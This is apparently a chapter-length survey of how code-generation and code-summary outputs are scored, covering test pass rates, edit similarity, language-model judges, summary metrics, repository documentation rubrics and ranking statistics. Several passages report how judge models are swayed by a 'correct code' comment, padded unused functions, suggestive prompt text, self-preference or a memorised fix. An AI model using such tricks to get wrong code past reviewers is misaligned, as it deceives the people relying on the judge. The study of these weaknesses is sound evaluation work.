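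More recent evidence from Copilot is more mixed. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compares candidate models' offline scores with their results in A/B experiments, using 18 pairs of measures. Candidates with higher rejection rates offline also had more suggestions dismissed by users, but the link with retained characters was less consistent. Another offline score was only weakly associated with online results among nine candidates. A company should therefore check its own offline scores against experiments before using them to choose a model.

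### A wrong completion as a draft

In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022) asked 49 professional programmers whether faulty completions are still useful as drafts. The programmers saw HumanEval tasks with a model's solution beside the reference solution, and rated how useful the model's code would be as a starting point and how much effort it would take to correct.

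The study had ratings for 290 outputs after excluding three participants' data. Participants considered 90 of the 213 outputs that failed the tests (42%) at least somewhat useful. One such output counted a number's even and odd digits but failed on negative numbers, an error that a call to `abs` would fix. Participants rated only two of the 77 outputs that passed (3%) below "somewhat useful". Usefulness had a correlation of 0.94 with low effort to correct the code.

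Passing the tests had a correlation of about 0.62 with usefulness, and ES had 0.48. Dibia and colleagues combined the two measures:

combined score = min(1, pass + ES)

Here, pass is 1 if the output passes the tests and 0 if it fails. The combined score correlated with usefulness at 0.70. In the shop's program, the correct line `total = qty * price` gets 1, so its low ES no longer matters. The wrong line `total = price + qty` still gets 0.95.

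The 42% probably overstates how often failing code is useful. Dibia and colleagues deliberately included many outputs that failed the tests but resembled the reference, which are the easiest to repair. The participants could also see the correct solution when they judged the effort, whereas a developer at work has to find the mistake first.

People do miss mistakes in suggested code. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026) describes a study of 55 students whose completion tool included some deliberately wrong suggestions to check their attention. Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions with Tab did worse on these checks, and those who looked at suggestions for longer did better. Part of this is unsurprising, since anyone who accepts nearly everything will accept the planted errors too. Weaker programmers may also accept more suggestions and notice fewer errors, so the study doesn't prove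 that quick acceptance causes mistakes. But it shows that a high acceptance rate can accompany poor checking.

Edits after acceptance are some evidence that developers find and fix such faults, but a developer may edit one part of a suggestion and overlook an error in another. Timing people until their code passes a good set of tests, as Mozannar and colleagues did, accounts for both the work a useful draft saves and the time spent finding its mistakes.

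## Using a language model as the judge

A judge model receives another model's output, with instructions for grading it, and returns a verdict or a score. It is faster than a maintainer and can work without tests or a working build, but it may approve code that merely looks right.

### What the judge receives

The shop's alternative line, `total = qty * price`, shows how different set-ups treat a correct answer unlike the reference solution:

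| The judge receives | Can it credit the line? |
|---|---|
| The task and the output | Yes, if it works out what the code does |
| The reference solution as well | Yes, but it may mistake the different order for an error |
| A rubric | Yes, unless a criterion describes the reference's design |
| Two outputs to compare | Only by preferring the line to the other output |
| The repository and a way to run code | Yes, and it can check by running the line |

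Comparing two outputs is the least suitable way to grade correctness, because the judge has to name a winner even if both outputs are right or both are wrong. Comparison works better for ranking models or choosing between candidate patches. Rubrics suit qualities that tests miss, and FrontierCode uses a judge for its code-quality criteria.

Language-model judges accept some outputs that string comparison rejects. *Next Edit Prediction* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models predict a developer's next edit in 210 cases, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro's output matched the developer's file exactly in 46.67% of cases and contained the developer's edit, possibly among others, in 62.38%. The judge accepted 68.57%, so at least 13 of the outputs it accepted lacked the developer's edit.

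With Claude 4 Sonnet, the judge rejected at least seven outputs that contained the developer's edit, possibly because of other changes in them. The study cites a strong correlation with the matching scores as evidence for its judge. This is weak evidence, because the judge is meant to give the right answer where matching fails.

### CODE-DITING, a small judge of correctness

Yang and colleagues built CODE-DITING in 2025 to decide whether a function does what its description asks, without a reference or tests. They trained it as follows:

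1. Small models wrote solutions to programming tasks, and tests labelled each solution correct or wrong.
2. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, judged each solution and wrote out its reasoning.
3. The researchers discarded judgements that contradicted the tests or contained incoherent reasoning. They kept 17,000, half of them about correct code.
4. They trained models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on these judgements.

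In use, CODE-DITING judges each function seven times and returns the majority verdict. If each judgement had a 70% chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority would be right 87% of the time. But all seven judgements come from the same model, so they are likely to share mistakes. Voting also makes a wrong verdict more likely for any function that the model misjudges more than half the time.

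The larger version did about as well as GPT-4o and slightly worse than DeepSeek-R1. The second column shows the accuracy of a judge that gives every function the more common label:

| Test set | Same verdict every time | GPT-4o | CODE-DITING 7B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-Judge | 75.0% | 87.3% | 88.3% | 92.5% |
| MBPP-Judge | 65.9% | 80.7% | 80.6% | 82.8% |
| BigCodeBench-Judge | 59.9% | 70.6% | 72.9% | 74.8% |

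All three judges did worst on the last set, which is the closest to repository work because its functions call many libraries. But all the functions stand alone, and small models wrote them, so the results are weak evidence of how well a judge would assess a capable agent's patch to a large project.

### AI reviewers on Django patches

Wrong patches that pass the benchmark's tests are harder for a judge to assess. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, collected 90 agent-written Django patches that had all passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. Sixty failed the stricter SWE-ABS tests and started with the label "wrong". The other 30 started as "correct".

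In November 2026, three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before answering. The reviewers had the issue and the repository with the patch applied. They could run commands and write their own tests, but had no internet access and did not receive the hidden tests or the developer's fix. They were told to fail a patch only if it left a requirement unmet or had a functional defect that mattered.

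After the reviews, Shen and colleagues rechecked all 90 labels and changed 11. Eight patches labelled wrong proved correct. For seven of these, the failing test checked an implementation detail that the issue did not specify, such as a helper's name or the text of a message. The eighth had failed a broken test. Three patches labelled correct proved wrong, because each mishandled an input that the developer's fix handled and no test had tried. That left 55 wrong patches and 35 correct ones:

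| Model | Effort | Wrong patches detected | Correct patches rejected | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 33% | 6% | 4.4 cents |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 53% | 6% | 9.5 cents |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 55% | 6% | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 35% | 6% | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 40% | 9% | 2.7 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 51% | 9% | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 22% | 6% | 0.2 cents |
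| Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 36% | 20% | 0.4 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 49% | 11% | 0.8 cents |

More effort helped every model, but even Opus at high effort accepted 45% of the wrong patches. Shen and colleagues estimate that about one in six Django patches that pass the original tests fails the stricter ones. At that rate, screening patches with Opus at medium effort would raise the share of correct ones modestly, from 83% to 91%.

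Correcting the labels changed the results more than the last increase in effort did. Measured against the original labels, Opus at high effort detected 45% of wrong patches and rejected 17% of correct ones. Correcting labels after seeing the verdicts can bias the results in the reviewers' favour, but Shen and colleagues checked every label, including those the reviewers agreed with, and used rules they had written beforehand.

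Some of the remaining labels are also doubtful. A separate check found that, for 32 of the 55 patches labelled wrong, the issue did not require the tested behaviour. If all 32 counted as correct, Opus at high effort would have detected 65% of the wrong patches but also rejected 25% of the correct ones. Opus 5.5 itself did this check and no person confirmed it, so these figures are only a guide to how much the labels matter.

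In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer's comments described the defect that the stricter test checks. Those reviewers may have thought the defect unimportant or outside the scope of the issue. In 18 of the 27 reviews that rejected a correct patch, the reviewer had found a real defect that the developer's own fix shares. Language models sorted these comments too, so the counts are uncertain.

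A judge that is given no reference fix may also remember one from training. Opus was given only the text of 67 issues, and for 38 of them it reproduced every line of the developer's fix that the text did not contain. When judging at medium effort, it accepted 64% of the wrong patches for issues whose fix it fully recalled and 27% for issues whose fix it only partly recalled. It may have accepted patches because they resembled the fix it remembered, but the issues it fully recalled may simply be harder to review.

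Shen develops Trust My Bot, a system for coding agents that uses this kind of review, but the results give little reason to use it.

### What happens when a reviewer becomes stricter

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves coding agents and AI reviewers together by repeatedly editing their programs and keeping the versions that do best. In the experiment on DeepSWE, which used GPT-6 Astra, six successive reviewers were almost useless as graders because each accepted between 82% and 100% of the patches that failed the benchmark's tests.

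The final reviewer applies each patch to a scratch copy of the repository and is far stricter than an earlier reviewer. On 337 patches that both judged, it accepted 19% of the failing ones, compared with 85% for the earlier reviewer, but also only 47% of the passing ones, compared with 89%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failing patches rejected and the share of passing patches accepted, rose from 52% to 64%. Random guessing would score 50%. The true figure for the final reviewer may be higher, because TestJack refuted many of the DeepSWE patches that pass the official tests.

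### Scoring quality separately from function

Other judges assess only whether working code is well written. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng et al., 2026) presents SessionFarmer, which turns records of developers' work with coding agents into benchmark tasks. Hidden tests determine whether a patch works. A judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then uses a rubric to score the patch's clarity, design and fit with the repository. Each quality gets 0 for a fault that should block a merge, 1 for acceptable work or 2 for clearly good work.

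The judge scores each patch three times. The patch passes if its median total is at least 3 and no quality gets a 0 more than once. Suppose that a patch for the shop's program charges every customer correctly but copies the same calculation into three files:

| Trial | Clarity | Design | Fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The median total is 4, but the patch fails because design scored 0 twice. A team that keeps this verdict separate from the test result can tell whether an agent writes broken code or untidy code.

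SessionFarmer drops a task if the developer's own patch fails the same check. This protects against rubrics that are too strict but not against a lenient judge. The judge rejected 2.1% of the patches that passed the tests on 242 public tasks, and 12.6% on 56 tasks from a company's internal repository. METR's maintainers rejected more than half of the test-passing patches they reviewed. The models and tasks were different, but the judge looks lenient on the public tasks by comparison.

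Four engineers who had written the company's original code reviewed the rubrics for 28 of the internal tasks and endorsed at least 97% of the criteria for each quality. They did not grade the agents' patches, so their approval supports the rubrics but not the judge's scores.

Lu and colleagues also used a judge, GPT-6 Astra, to check the tests of DeepSWE. The tests had passed 19.7% of the patches that the judge labeled wrong and failed 27.8% of those it labeled correct. Datacurve had used its judge to estimate these error rates at 0.3% and 1.1%. The two studies used different patches, but a difference this large suggests that the estimated accuracy of a test suite depends heavily on the judge.

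### Order, length and confident comments

The order of two outputs can sway a judge that compares them. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 judges pairs of outputs in both orders and compared their choices with developers' choices. On code completions, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the developer on 68.1% of the pairs where it made the same choice in both orders. Its score over all pairs was 55.6%, which implies that it changed its choice or gave no valid one on about 18% of them.

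The usual remedy for order effects is to show the judge each pair in both orders and discard verdicts that change. This removes the effect of order but leaves some pairs undecided, and the judge may still be wrong about the others. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) instead had judges grade each output alone, so order could not influence them.

Other features of the prompt can also affect a judge's accuracy. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) added irrelevant or suggestive text to the judge's prompt while leaving the code unchanged. A distraction lowered one GPT-based judge's accuracy at choosing between generated tests from 77.46% to 62.51%. Text that favoured one answer raised accuracy when that answer was right and lowered it when it was wrong. Zhao and colleagues recommend that studies report how sensitive a judge is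 to such changes, along with its accuracy.

Longer code can look more convincing to a language model judge. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), adding six unused functions to wrong Python programs raised the share that Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted from 36.5% to 55.1%. Adding just one had no consistent effect across the judges tested.

A comment at the top of a program that read "correct code" also led judges to accept more wrong answers:

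| Judge | Wrong Python programs accepted | With the comment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.9% | 49.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.5% | 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.3% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.5% | 41.9% |

Comments implying that an expert had written the code had much smaller effects. Comments that misdescribed the task made judges reject correct programs, lowering the share of correct Java programs that GPT-4o accepted from 86.5% to 59.8%. This study used judges from 2024 and early 2025 and programs for short competition problems, so the effects may differ for current models and whole repositories.

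Moon and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash write test cases before judging each program. The "correct code" comment then raised its false-accept rate by 6.7 percentage points instead of 11.7. But the judge also became less accurate on unaltered programs, accepting 63.8% of the correct ones instead of 79.7%.

Removing comments before grading, as Yang and colleagues did for CODE-DITING, eliminates this problem. It is better suited to judging correctness than quality, because a maintainer would care about misleading or missing comments.

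### Preference for a model's own output

A judge may also favour text from its own model. The clearest measurement comes from scientific papers rather than code. Iacob and colleagues used GPT-5.5 both to write papers and to review them, and one reviewer accepted machine-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones. This does not prove self-preference, since the system had selected writers whose papers its reviewers rated highly, and the machine-written and human papers may have differed in quality.

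The researchers then rewarded new reviewers for rejecting machine-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted machine-written and human papers at similar rates (29% to 31% and 32%), but it agreed with the actual decisions on human papers only 80% of the time, compared with 88% for the more lenient reviewer.

Yang and colleagues checked whether CODE-DITING's verdicts on code depended on which model had written it. The verdicts were consistent in 93% to 98% of cases when the code came from GPT-4o or Claude 3.5. This is reassuring, but neither model belongs to the families that CODE-DITING was built from, so the check could not detect a preference for code from those families. Using a judge from a different company than the model that wrote the code is a sensible precaution, though the two companies' models may still share weaknesses.

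### Agreement with developers

Mittal and colleagues also measured how well people could predict developers' choices. The table gives the best judge's agreement on pairs where its choice did not depend on the order, and the agreement between the developer and a majority of human annotators on 30 examples of each kind:

| Kind of output | Best judge | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Completions | 68.1% | 83.3% |
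| Edits that follow an instruction | 56.1% | 66.7% |
| Chat answers about code | 67.4% | 70.0% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the best judges were only 6 to 18 points better than chance. With just 30 examples per row, the human figures are imprecise, and the gap for chat answers could easily be due to chance. The comparison also slightly favours the judges because it leaves out the pairs on which they contradicted themselves.

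In chat, language-model judges preferred longer explanations of code, while developers preferred shorter ones. For completions, the judges gave more weight than developers to whether the code worked and less to whether it was clear.

Developers' choices are an imperfect standard, however. The completion pairs come from Copilot Arena, where users strongly favoured the upper completion, so a judge that correctly picks the better code could still disagree with them.

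## Scoring summaries of code, which cannot be run

A summary of code may be a sentence above a function or a guide of several pages. A grader cannot run either, so it has to compare the summary with someone else's text or judge its description of the code.

The reference summary is often poor. In *Semantic Similarity Metrics for Evaluating Source Code Summarization*, Haque, Eberhart and colleagues (2022) asked 30 professional programmers to rate two summaries of each of 210 Java methods (functions in a class), one by the developer and one by a simple neural network. On average, the programmers found the developers' summaries less accurate than the network's, though more complete. For a method that builds a search query, the network wrote "build a query from the given string", which is safe but uninformative, while the developer mentioned a spatial query and the plugin whose syntax it follows.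 In *Evaluating Code Summarization Techniques*, Mastropaolo and Di Penta (2023) show a method whose reference summary is only a note that nobody has documented it yet. Developers also change code without updating the comments, so a reference that was once true may now be false.

Whether a summary is good also depends on who reads it. Someone maintaining the shop's program may need to know which function refunds a card, while someone answering customers' emails needs to know how late an order can be cancelled.

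### A false summary that scores higher than a true one

Suppose the shop's program has this small module:

```python
def can_cancel(order):
    return not order.shipped

def cancel(order):
    if not can_cancel(order):
        raise CancelError(order.id)
    order.cancelled = True
    refund(order.card, order.total)
```

The developer's summary is "Cancels an order before it ships and refunds the card." Two models write summaries of their own. The table scores them with BLEU, using single words and pairs, and with the F1 version of ROUGE-L:

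| Summary | True? | BLEU (N = 2) | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels an order after it ships and refunds the card. | No | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Lets customers call off unshipped purchases and get their money back. | Yes | 0 | 0.10 |

The false summary repeats nine of the reference's ten words. The only word that the true one shares with the reference is "and".

METEOR, which also matches word stems and synonyms, could give the true summary some credit, as could a comparison of learned vectors, since "call off" and "cancel" have similar meanings. Either could still miss the false summary, because "before" and "after" appear in similar sentences. Haque and colleagues point out that word overlap counts one wrong word whether a summary replaces "delete" with "add", which reverses the meaning, or with "remove", which preserves it.

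Scoring by wording can fail just as badly on real cases. *Deep Assessment of Code Review Generation Approaches* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied review comments, another kind of prose about code. In one case, a reviewer had written that a call to `super` wasn't needed, and a model wrote "Unnecessary call to super". Human graders gave the model's comment top marks, but its BLEU score was 17.53 out of 100. Another reviewer had written "swallow?", meaning that the code caught an error and ignored it. A tool's unrelated comment, "stringbuilder?", scored 70.71 because the question mark made up half of each text. On a set of 5,164 generated comments, scoring by meaning instead of wording raised the correlation with human grades from 0.22 to 0.47.

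### Human ratings of one-sentence summaries

Most studies that compare metrics with people's opinions use summaries of single functions. Mastropaolo and Di Penta describe one by Roy and colleagues (2021), who collected 226 surveys from researchers and practitioners. Each survey covered six Java methods, each with one summary by the developer and five by models. Participants rated how concise, fluent and adequate each summary was, and gave it an overall score out of 100.

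Roy and colleagues found that when two models' average scores differed by less than two points, no metric they tested reliably showed which model people preferred. Above two points, METEOR did so reliably, but BLEU did not. Evtikhiev and Sokolov, who describe the study, also list ChrF and BERTScore among the metrics that agreed best with people's judgments.

Averages over a whole test set hide errors on individual summaries, which programmers read. Robinson and Kummerfeld (2025), in *Simple and Effective Baselines for Code Summarisation Evaluation*, measured how well metrics ranked individual summaries, using the human ratings from both earlier studies. The table gives each metric's rank correlation with those ratings. SentenceBERT and voyage-code-3 turn each text into a vector and compare the vectors.

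| Metric | Compares the summary with | Overall quality (Roy and colleagues) | Similarity to the reference (Haque and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | Reference | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| BLEU | Reference | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| METEOR | Reference | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| SentenceBERT | Reference | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| voyage-code-3 | Reference | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| SIDE | Code | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Claude 3 Opus as judge | Code and reference | 0.47 | 0.57 |
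| Claude 3 Opus as judge | Code | 0.46 | 0.61 |

METEOR and the vector methods are good at measuring how similar two summaries are, but much worse at measuring how good a summary is. Better similarity metrics can't close this gap. In the original study by Haque and colleagues, people's ratings of similarity correlated at only 0.55 with their ratings of accuracy. SentenceBERT reached 0.52, so even a metric that perfectly reproduced people's similarity ratings would have gained very little.

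The figures also depend on the software that computes them. From the same similarity ratings, Haque and colleagues obtained 0.72 for BLEU and 0.80 for ROUGE-L, far above the 0.55 and 0.47 in the table. Different implementations may explain much of this gap. *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* (2021) attributes differences between versions of BLEU to whether they average over sentences or score the whole test set at once, how they treat n-grams with no match, and bugs. BLEU scores from two papers are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same version.

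Researchers have been slow to act on these findings. Robinson and Kummerfeld looked at ten papers from 2024 that proposed ways to summarise code, and six reported only word-overlap scores. *Not All Tokens Matter* (January 2026) still described BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR as popular because they are simple and reproducible.

### SIDE compares the summary with the code

Mastropaolo and Di Penta designed SIDE to score a summary without a reference summary. A neural network turns a method and its summary into two vectors, and the score is the cosine similarity between them, from −1 to 1. They trained the network on 164,923 Java methods, pairing each with its developer's summary as a good example and another method's summary as a bad one. The network learned to place the method's vector near the first and far from the second. For about 15% of the methods, they added a harder bad example, a comment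 from inside the method that described less than a quarter of its statements, but these additions made almost no difference to the results.

The researchers then tested 40 metrics on 5,201 of the ratings Roy and colleagues had collected. Many duplicated one another, so the researchers kept ten and fitted a statistical model to see what each one added. SIDE had the strongest link with all four human ratings. With every metric on a scale of 0 to 5, one more point on SIDE raised the odds of a higher adequacy rating by 63%, compared with 11% for SentenceBERT.

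A very crude measure came second, at 37%. It is the share of the summary's words that also occur in the code, allowing for one changed letter. It would be useless on the shop's module, because neither "before" nor "after" occurs in the code, so the false summary gets the same score as the developer's. SIDE may do little better, because its bad examples were irrelevant or incomplete, and it was not trained to detect a summary with one wrong word.

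One generated summary was identical to the developer's, so the similarity metrics gave it full marks. People thought it poor, and SIDE gave it 0.15. However, SIDE also gave 0.87 to a summary that was correct but too generic to be very useful.

SIDE was trained only on Java, so it works less well on Python. On a further set of ratings, Robinson and Kummerfeld found that its correlation with adequacy was 0.26 for Java and 0.10 for Python. It did best of all the metrics on a question closer to repository work, whether a summary helps to explain why a method exists in its project. Its correlation there was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for SentenceBERT and a slightly negative value for METEOR. This is surprising because SIDE is given the method but nothing else from the project. The set was also small (240 pairs of summaries).

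A judge model can also work from the code alone, without a reference summary. Robinson and Kummerfeld had the judge rate how accurate a summary was, and removing the reference made no significant difference to how well its ratings agreed with people's. Where references were bad, the other metrics' correlation with adequacy fell sharply, but the judge's didn't.

Two of their results call for caution. Claude gave the highest possible rating to 92.7% of the summaries it had written. Some of those ratings may have been deserved, but Robinson and Kummerfeld sensibly recommend using a vector metric alongside the judge. They also tried asking the judge about one quality at a time. When asked whether a summary contained only necessary information, the judge gave answers that correlated more strongly with people's ratings of adequacy (0.59) than with their ratings of conciseness (0.35). The judge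 was apparently rating overall quality whatever the question.

These numbers cannot be applied to documentation of a module or repository. A sentence about one function can be right or wrong in only a few ways, and a judge can read the whole function. A guide of several pages involves choices about what to include, and its claims may rest on dozens of files.

### How Long Code Arena compares two documents

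Bogomolov and colleagues first considered ChrF for the module summaries in Long Code Arena, because earlier work had found it the best of the word- and character-matching metrics for summaries of code. On long documents it hardly distinguished one text from another. They replaced it with CompScore, which works as follows:

1. Give a judge model the relevant code, the human document and the generated one.
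2. Have it estimate the probability that the generated document explains and fits the code better.
3. Swap the two documents and ask again.
4. Average the two probabilities and multiply by 100.

If the judge gives the generated document a probability of 0.7 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, CompScore is 55. The human document would score 50 against itself.

Averaging prevents the order from favouring either document, but it hides how much the order mattered. A judge that always gave 0.9 to whichever document came first would give each document 0.9 in one order and 0.1 in the other, which averages to a score of 50 for any pair of texts. A score near 50 can therefore mean that the documents are equally good or that the judge cannot tell them apart. Reporting how often the judge's preference changed with the order would distinguish these cases.

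GPT-4 scored highest, at 57.3, and the best open model, Llama2-70B, scored 48.2. Taken at face value, these scores mean that GPT-4 documented the modules better than their developers had. This is possible, since the human texts are of mixed quality. But the judge was Mistral-7B, a small model even for 2024, and judge models' bias toward long explanations could produce the same result. The score also measures only whether a document beats the human one, so a mediocre text can win where the human one is out of date.

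Bogomolov and colleagues reduced this risk by reading 461 candidate documents and keeping the 216 that summarised the code and that someone could have written from the code alone. Each model also receives a one-sentence brief that partly specifies the intended reader by indicating whether the developers wanted a tutorial or a reference page.

### Rubrics for a whole repository

*CodeWiki* replaces the single comparison with a long list of requirements. Its benchmark covers seven repositories in seven programming languages. Three models each turn a project's official documentation into a tree of weighted requirements, and the three trees are merged into one. Judges from three model families then decide whether the generated documentation meets each requirement at the lowest level of the tree. Each of these requirements is scored by averaging the judges' yes-or-no verdicts, and each branch's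 score is the weighted average of the scores below it.

Suppose the shop's rubric has a payments branch with weight 3 and a search branch with weight 1. Payments contains refunds (weight 2), which two of three judges accept, and card storage (weight 1), which all three accept. The payments branch scores (2 × 0.67 + 1 × 1)/3 = 0.78. If the documentation never mentions search, that branch scores 0 and the total is (3 × 0.78 + 1 × 0)/4, or 58%.

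A text can score well under this scheme even if it is organised quite differently from the official documentation. But the rubric comes from that documentation, so it has the same gaps and mistakes, and it gives no credit for a useful explanation that the developers never wrote.

The *CodeWiki* system, which generates documentation, averaged 68.79%, and its commercial rival DeepWiki averaged 64.06%. The evidence that people would agree with this ranking is thin. A business analyst, an AI researcher and a software engineer each compared the two systems' output for three repositories, without knowing which was which, and preferred *CodeWiki* in seven of nine cases. If each choice were a coin toss, *CodeWiki* would win at least seven about 9% of the time. *CodeWiki* had also scored higher under the rubric on all three repositories. The study included neither of the two projects on which DeepWiki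 had scored higher, so it could not show whether people would prefer DeepWiki on those. The paper also reports that the models' rubrics were about 74% alike in meaning, but this measures agreement between models, and people have not checked the rubrics thoroughly.

Other rubrics use general standards. *Standards-Guided and Dependency-Aware Code-Level Documentation Generation* (2026) has a judge give marks from 1 to 5 on 14 qualities taken from an international standard for software documentation, or on 12 taken from GitHub's style guide. Such a list works for any project and needs no reference, but it can't include specific requirements, such as that the shop's documentation explain when cancelling stops being possible. The judge in Robinson and Kummerfeld's experiment could not distinguish even two qualities, so the 14 marks may overlap heavily, though newer judges may be better at this.

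*DoGBench* offers stronger evidence of agreement with people. Each of its 292 tasks gives an agent a repository and either a code change or a report of missing documentation. In 87 tasks, the right response is to leave the documentation alone. For the other 205, a research agent drafts criteria based on what readers need to know, and a second model challenges them. No criterion can be justified by the human-written text alone. A patch earns a point for each requirement it meets and loses one for each prohibited fault, such as an invented command. The score is this total divided by the number of requirements that apply.

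A critical failure limits the score to 60 out of 100. If a page about cancelling orders met nine of ten requirements but told readers that they could cancel after shipping, its score would drop from 90 to 60. FrontierCode would give a score of 0 to a patch that failed a blocker. The paper describes the limit as a policy choice that isn't based on measured editing time or maintainers' decisions, so a score of 60 doesn't mean that a page is more than half usable.

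On 21 tasks, the rubrics contained 89% of what maintainers had separately asked for, weighted by importance. The scoring model agreed with human graders on 93.9% of 330 criteria from 20 tasks, although one of the paper's authors had settled the disagreements among those graders. A task has about four critical criteria on average, so if the model is wrong on 6% of criteria and its errors are independent, it gets all four right for only 78% of patches.

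The best of seven agents scored 47.3. The score combines the quality of an agent's patches with its success at leaving documentation alone when no change was needed.

### Checking claims, answering questions and doing a task

Another approach is to split a summary into separate claims and check each one against the code. The shop's false summary contains three claims: that the function cancels an order, that it does so after shipping, and that it refunds the card. A judge or a person who reads `can_cancel` will reject the second. Some claims can also be tested by running the code. A test that tries to cancel a shipped order gets an error, which proves the second claim false.

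Claim checking needs no reference and shows the writer exactly what to correct, but it misses whatever the summary leaves out. For example, "This module contains two functions" can be true but useless as a summary. In an audit of 1,267 documentation patches, *DoGBench* found technical inaccuracies in 36.6% and invented content in 6.1%, but the most common fault, in 45.5%, was missing information that left readers unable to finish their task. Claim checking would find most of the inaccuracies and invented content but few of the omissions. It also cannot settle claims about why the code exists, because the reasons are often not in the code. Mastropaolo and Di Penta make a similar objection to tools that detect comments inconsistent with the code, since a consistent comment may still be wordy or hard to read.

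Questions can reveal what a summary omits. Robinson and Kummerfeld blanked out each noun phrase in the reference in turn, gave a model the generated summary and asked it to fill the gap. They scored the summary by the average similarity between the model's answers and the missing phrases. The method did no better than word overlap, possibly because it tests only noun phrases. For the shop's module, the blanks would fall on "an order", "it" and "the card", all of which the false summary supplies, but not on "before".

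Questions for testing a summary are better drawn from the code or from what users want to know. SWD-Bench, which *DoGBench* describes, scores a repository's documentation by how well a model can use it to answer questions about what the software does. This method allows for many correct answers, because two documents that present the same facts in different ways can both score full marks. It misses any error that no question covers. The model may also answer correctly from general knowledge or from having seen the project in training, so evaluators should also ask it the questions without the documentation. If it gets 60% right without the documentation and 80% with it, they should credit the documentation with at most 20 percentage points. The score can also overstate how useful the documentation is to people, because a model will read a long, badly organised page to the end and a person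 might not.

The most direct way to test a summary is to have people use it in a task. Stapleton and colleagues (whose study Mastropaolo and Di Penta also describe) had 45 students and professional developers answer questions about functions with either human-written or generated summaries. They did significantly better with the human-written ones. Among the generated summaries, BLEU and ROUGE scores did not correlate with how well people understood the code. The models that wrote those summaries are long out of date, but the result still counts against the two metrics, because the main purpose of a summary is to help people understand code.

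Such experiments are slow, and their results are specific to the tasks and readers tested. An experienced developer may notice that a summary contradicts the code and ignore it, so an error that would mislead a beginner does no harm in the experiment. A task about refunds will not reveal an error in the summary of the shipping code. An agent could attempt many more tasks than a group of volunteers, but it would have to work from the documentation alone, because it could otherwise read the code.

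## When a change of metric changes which model looks best

A stricter grader lowers scores, which matters to someone deciding whether any model is good enough for a job. Someone choosing between two models also needs to know whether the stricter grader changes which one scores higher.

### Counting the pairs on which two metrics agree

Kendall's tau measures how similar two rankings are by going through every pair of models. A pair agrees if both metrics put the same model ahead, and disagrees if they put different models ahead. With n models there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and:

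tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

Tau is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if half the pairs agree and half disagree.

ExecRepoBench, a completion benchmark from December 2024, makes a good worked example because it gives every model both an edit similarity (ES) and a pass rate. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *EXECREPOBENCH*, hid expressions, statements, functions and random stretches of code in 50 Python repositories, which gave them 1,164 tasks with tests. The models are now history. These five results come from a table of 33, and they appear here because they disagree:

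| Model | ES | Rank by ES | Pass rate | Rank by pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-Coder 33B | 45.7 | 1 | 32.8% | 2 |
| StarCoder 7B | 30.3 | 2 | 33.8% | 1 |
| CodeGemma 2B | 24.6 | 3 | 19.6% | 5 |
| Code-Llama 70B | 10.0 | 4 | 24.9% | 4 |
| Granite-Coder 8B | 1.9 | 5 | 29.1% | 3 |

Five models form ten pairs. DS-Coder and StarCoder each beat the other three models on both metrics, so six pairs keep the same order. Switching metrics reverses the order of DS-Coder and StarCoder, and also the order of CodeGemma, Code-Llama and Granite-Coder, which adds three more reversed pairs. With six pairs in the same order and four reversed, tau is (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2. Shuffling five models at random would give a tau of at least 0.2 in 41% of cases.

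Many papers report Spearman's rank correlation instead. It uses the difference d between each model's two ranks:

Spearman's correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

The rank differences in the table are 1, 1, 2, 0 and 2, and their squares add up to 10, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − 60/120 = 0.5. The tau for the same data is 0.2, so a tau from one paper can't be compared with a Spearman correlation from another.

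ES and pass rate agree better over the full table. Two of the 33 rows are identical, and across the 32 distinct rows tau is about 0.43, so the two metrics rank roughly 70% of pairs in the same order. Leaving out only Granite-Coder 8B raises tau to 0.50.

### A result that is hard to believe

Granite-Coder 8B's scores are too strange to support Yang and colleagues' use of the model as evidence that ES misjudges good code. They cite it because it has a good pass rate and a very low ES. On the 34 tasks that hide a single line, its ES is 0.0, yet it passes 20 of them (58.8%), more than any other model except DS-Coder 33B.

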